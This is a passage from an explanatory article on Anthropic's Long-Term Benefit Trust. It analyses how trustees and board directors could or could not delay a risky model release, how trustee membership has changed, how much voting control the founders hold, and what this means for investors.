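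The staff would need to reach the directors quickly, because the board normally hears about a release decision afterwards, and the quarterly summary of staff reports that California requires might also come after the launch. Trustees could use their right to information to ask for the test results, but they could not order a delay. Anthropic states in its prospectus that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit points out, so they would have to work through the directors.

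If the three directors that the Trust can choose alone all want the delay, the result depends on the fourth seat.

| Fourth Trust seat | For the delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director supports the delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Director supports Amodei | 3 | 4 | Release |
| Seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Release, if the chief executive can still break ties |

The delay therefore needs the votes of all four of the Trust's directors. If each had an 80% chance of supporting it and decided independently, it would pass 41% of the time. On the five-seat board planned in 2023, it would have needed three such directors and passed 51% of the time. Real directors influence one another, so the true odds would differ.

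If the board approved the delay and Amodei ignored it, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive. He would still be a director, because the Trust can only remove directors elected through Class T. The board overseeing his successor would therefore include him.

If the fourth director sided with Amodei, the trustees could try to remove that person. That would turn a four-to-three defeat into a three-to-three tie, which Amodei would win if he still had the deciding vote. The trustees would then need a replacement, and the committee might withhold its consent. Even if it agreed, the new director would owe duties to Anthropic and could not properly promise to vote for the delay before seeing the evidence. A careful search could take months, and Amodei could release the model during that time unless someone had ordered a halt.

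The founders might try to override the Trust after a successful delay. Amodei and his sister have two of the founders' seven votes, so they would need two more for a majority. If the founders didn't reach a majority, the votes of the Class F share would follow those of ordinary stockholders, who would probably want a prompt release more than the safety staff would. On thezvi's reading, an override would also need the employees' support.

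Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, but unlike OpenAI's staff, they would have a legal way to help reverse the decision. The dispute could divide them more evenly than it did OpenAI's staff, because the directors would be holding back one model and could explain why. But if the directors also dismissed Amodei, they would run the same risk as OpenAI's board.

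The safety staff would therefore do best to persuade four directors early and ask for a delay that Amodei could accept without losing his job. The Trust is better suited to choosing directors who would listen to that request than to winning an open fight with the founders.

### The trustees and their record

Only one of the original five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is still there.

| Trustees in 2023 | Position at the time |
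|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity |

| Trustees in October 2026 | Background |
|---|---|
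| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Still head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security |
| One empty seat | |

Christiano, the Trust's best-known specialist in AI alignment, has left, and nobody with a similar career has replaced him. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October, weeks before the public filing. Anthropic still describes the Trust as having expertise in AI safety, but that expertise is hard to see in its current members' careers. thezvi says the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

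The new trustees may still be useful, because their main job is to choose directors and they can ask outside specialists to explain a test result. Someone who has run a central bank may also find it easier than a young researcher would to tell a chief executive that he is wrong. But trustees with little technical experience depend more on Anthropic to tell them which results should worry them.

The directors they have chosen have similar strengths. Hastings co-founded Netflix and is Anthropic's lead independent director, Liddell worked in the Trump White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's experience is particularly relevant because drug companies have to prove that their products are safe before selling them. None of the three made a career in AI safety research.

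Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Narasimhan's appointment had given directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board. This was well before the four-year deadline, which the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston puts at September 2027. Kingston answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects a majority as promised. By October, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, and the directors it had chosen were only equal in number to the other directors. One of the Trust's own seats was also empty, leaving four trustees who could split two against two. These vacancies help the chief executive more than anyone else, though vacancies are common on any board.

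There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or opposing Anthropic's management. Its members may have agreed with the company. People who already worked with Anthropic selected them, partly for their good judgement, and the chief executive is consulted about new members. They may also have changed decisions in private, which would be a sensible way to use influence and leave no trace. Or they may have disagreed and concluded that they could not win.

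Two decisions in 2026 gave the trustees good reason to speak up. In February Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The board must consult the Trust on changes to the safety policy, but the trustees' advice is not public. Later in the year the founders gained 50.1% of the general votes. Delaware law requires a board to approve such a change to a company's certificate, so the Trust's directors must have either supported it or lost the vote. They could have had good reason to support it, since it shields Anthropic from a takeover, but it also strengthened the people best placed to override the Trust.

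Anthropic could make the Trust's silence easier to interpret by publishing a short annual report on how often trustees had asked for information, how often the company had refused, and whether they had objected to any major decision. Trustees would look weak if they had never asked for anything, but influential if they had objected three times and changed the company's plans twice. The report would not need to give details of the plans to show this.

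### Protection for the public and for investors

The Trust's designers would say they expected no open conflict. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the Trust would stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrate on extreme events. It argued that profit and public benefit support each other in most decisions. The Trust can work without ever dismissing anyone, as long as directors know that trustees will ask how carefully they checked for catastrophic risks. This defence is reasonable, but it holds only if directors believe the trustees would be willing to replace them and could survive the founders' response.

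Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Class A shareholders who thought the trustees were wasting money on needless delays could do little except sell their shares.

Buyers knew this in advance, because Anthropic put the structure on the cover of its prospectus and created the founders' share before selling stock to the public. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare, by contrast, are in court in Delaware because they tried to gain stronger control seven years after listing. The Legal 500 treats setting up such control before listing as a fair bargain, in which investors accept weaker votes and the share price reflects it.

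Investors in technology companies with special voting shares have done well on average. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The voting rights may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them. Investors also can't infer much about the Trust from these figures, since a founder who keeps control normally wants the shares to rise, while the trustees are chosen because they gain nothing from a rise.

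Investors may nevertheless need the Trust more than they expect. Suppose the founders wanted Anthropic to buy another company they owned for twice its value. Public stockholders could not outvote them, but the directors elected by the Trust might refuse. The trustees must consider stockholders' financial interests along with the public's, and they would gain nothing from the purchase. A "good governance body", as thezvi calls it, would be well suited to stopping such a deal. It is less clear that the same trustees would recognise a dangerous model in time, or that they could hold it back if the founders and most staff wanted to sell it.
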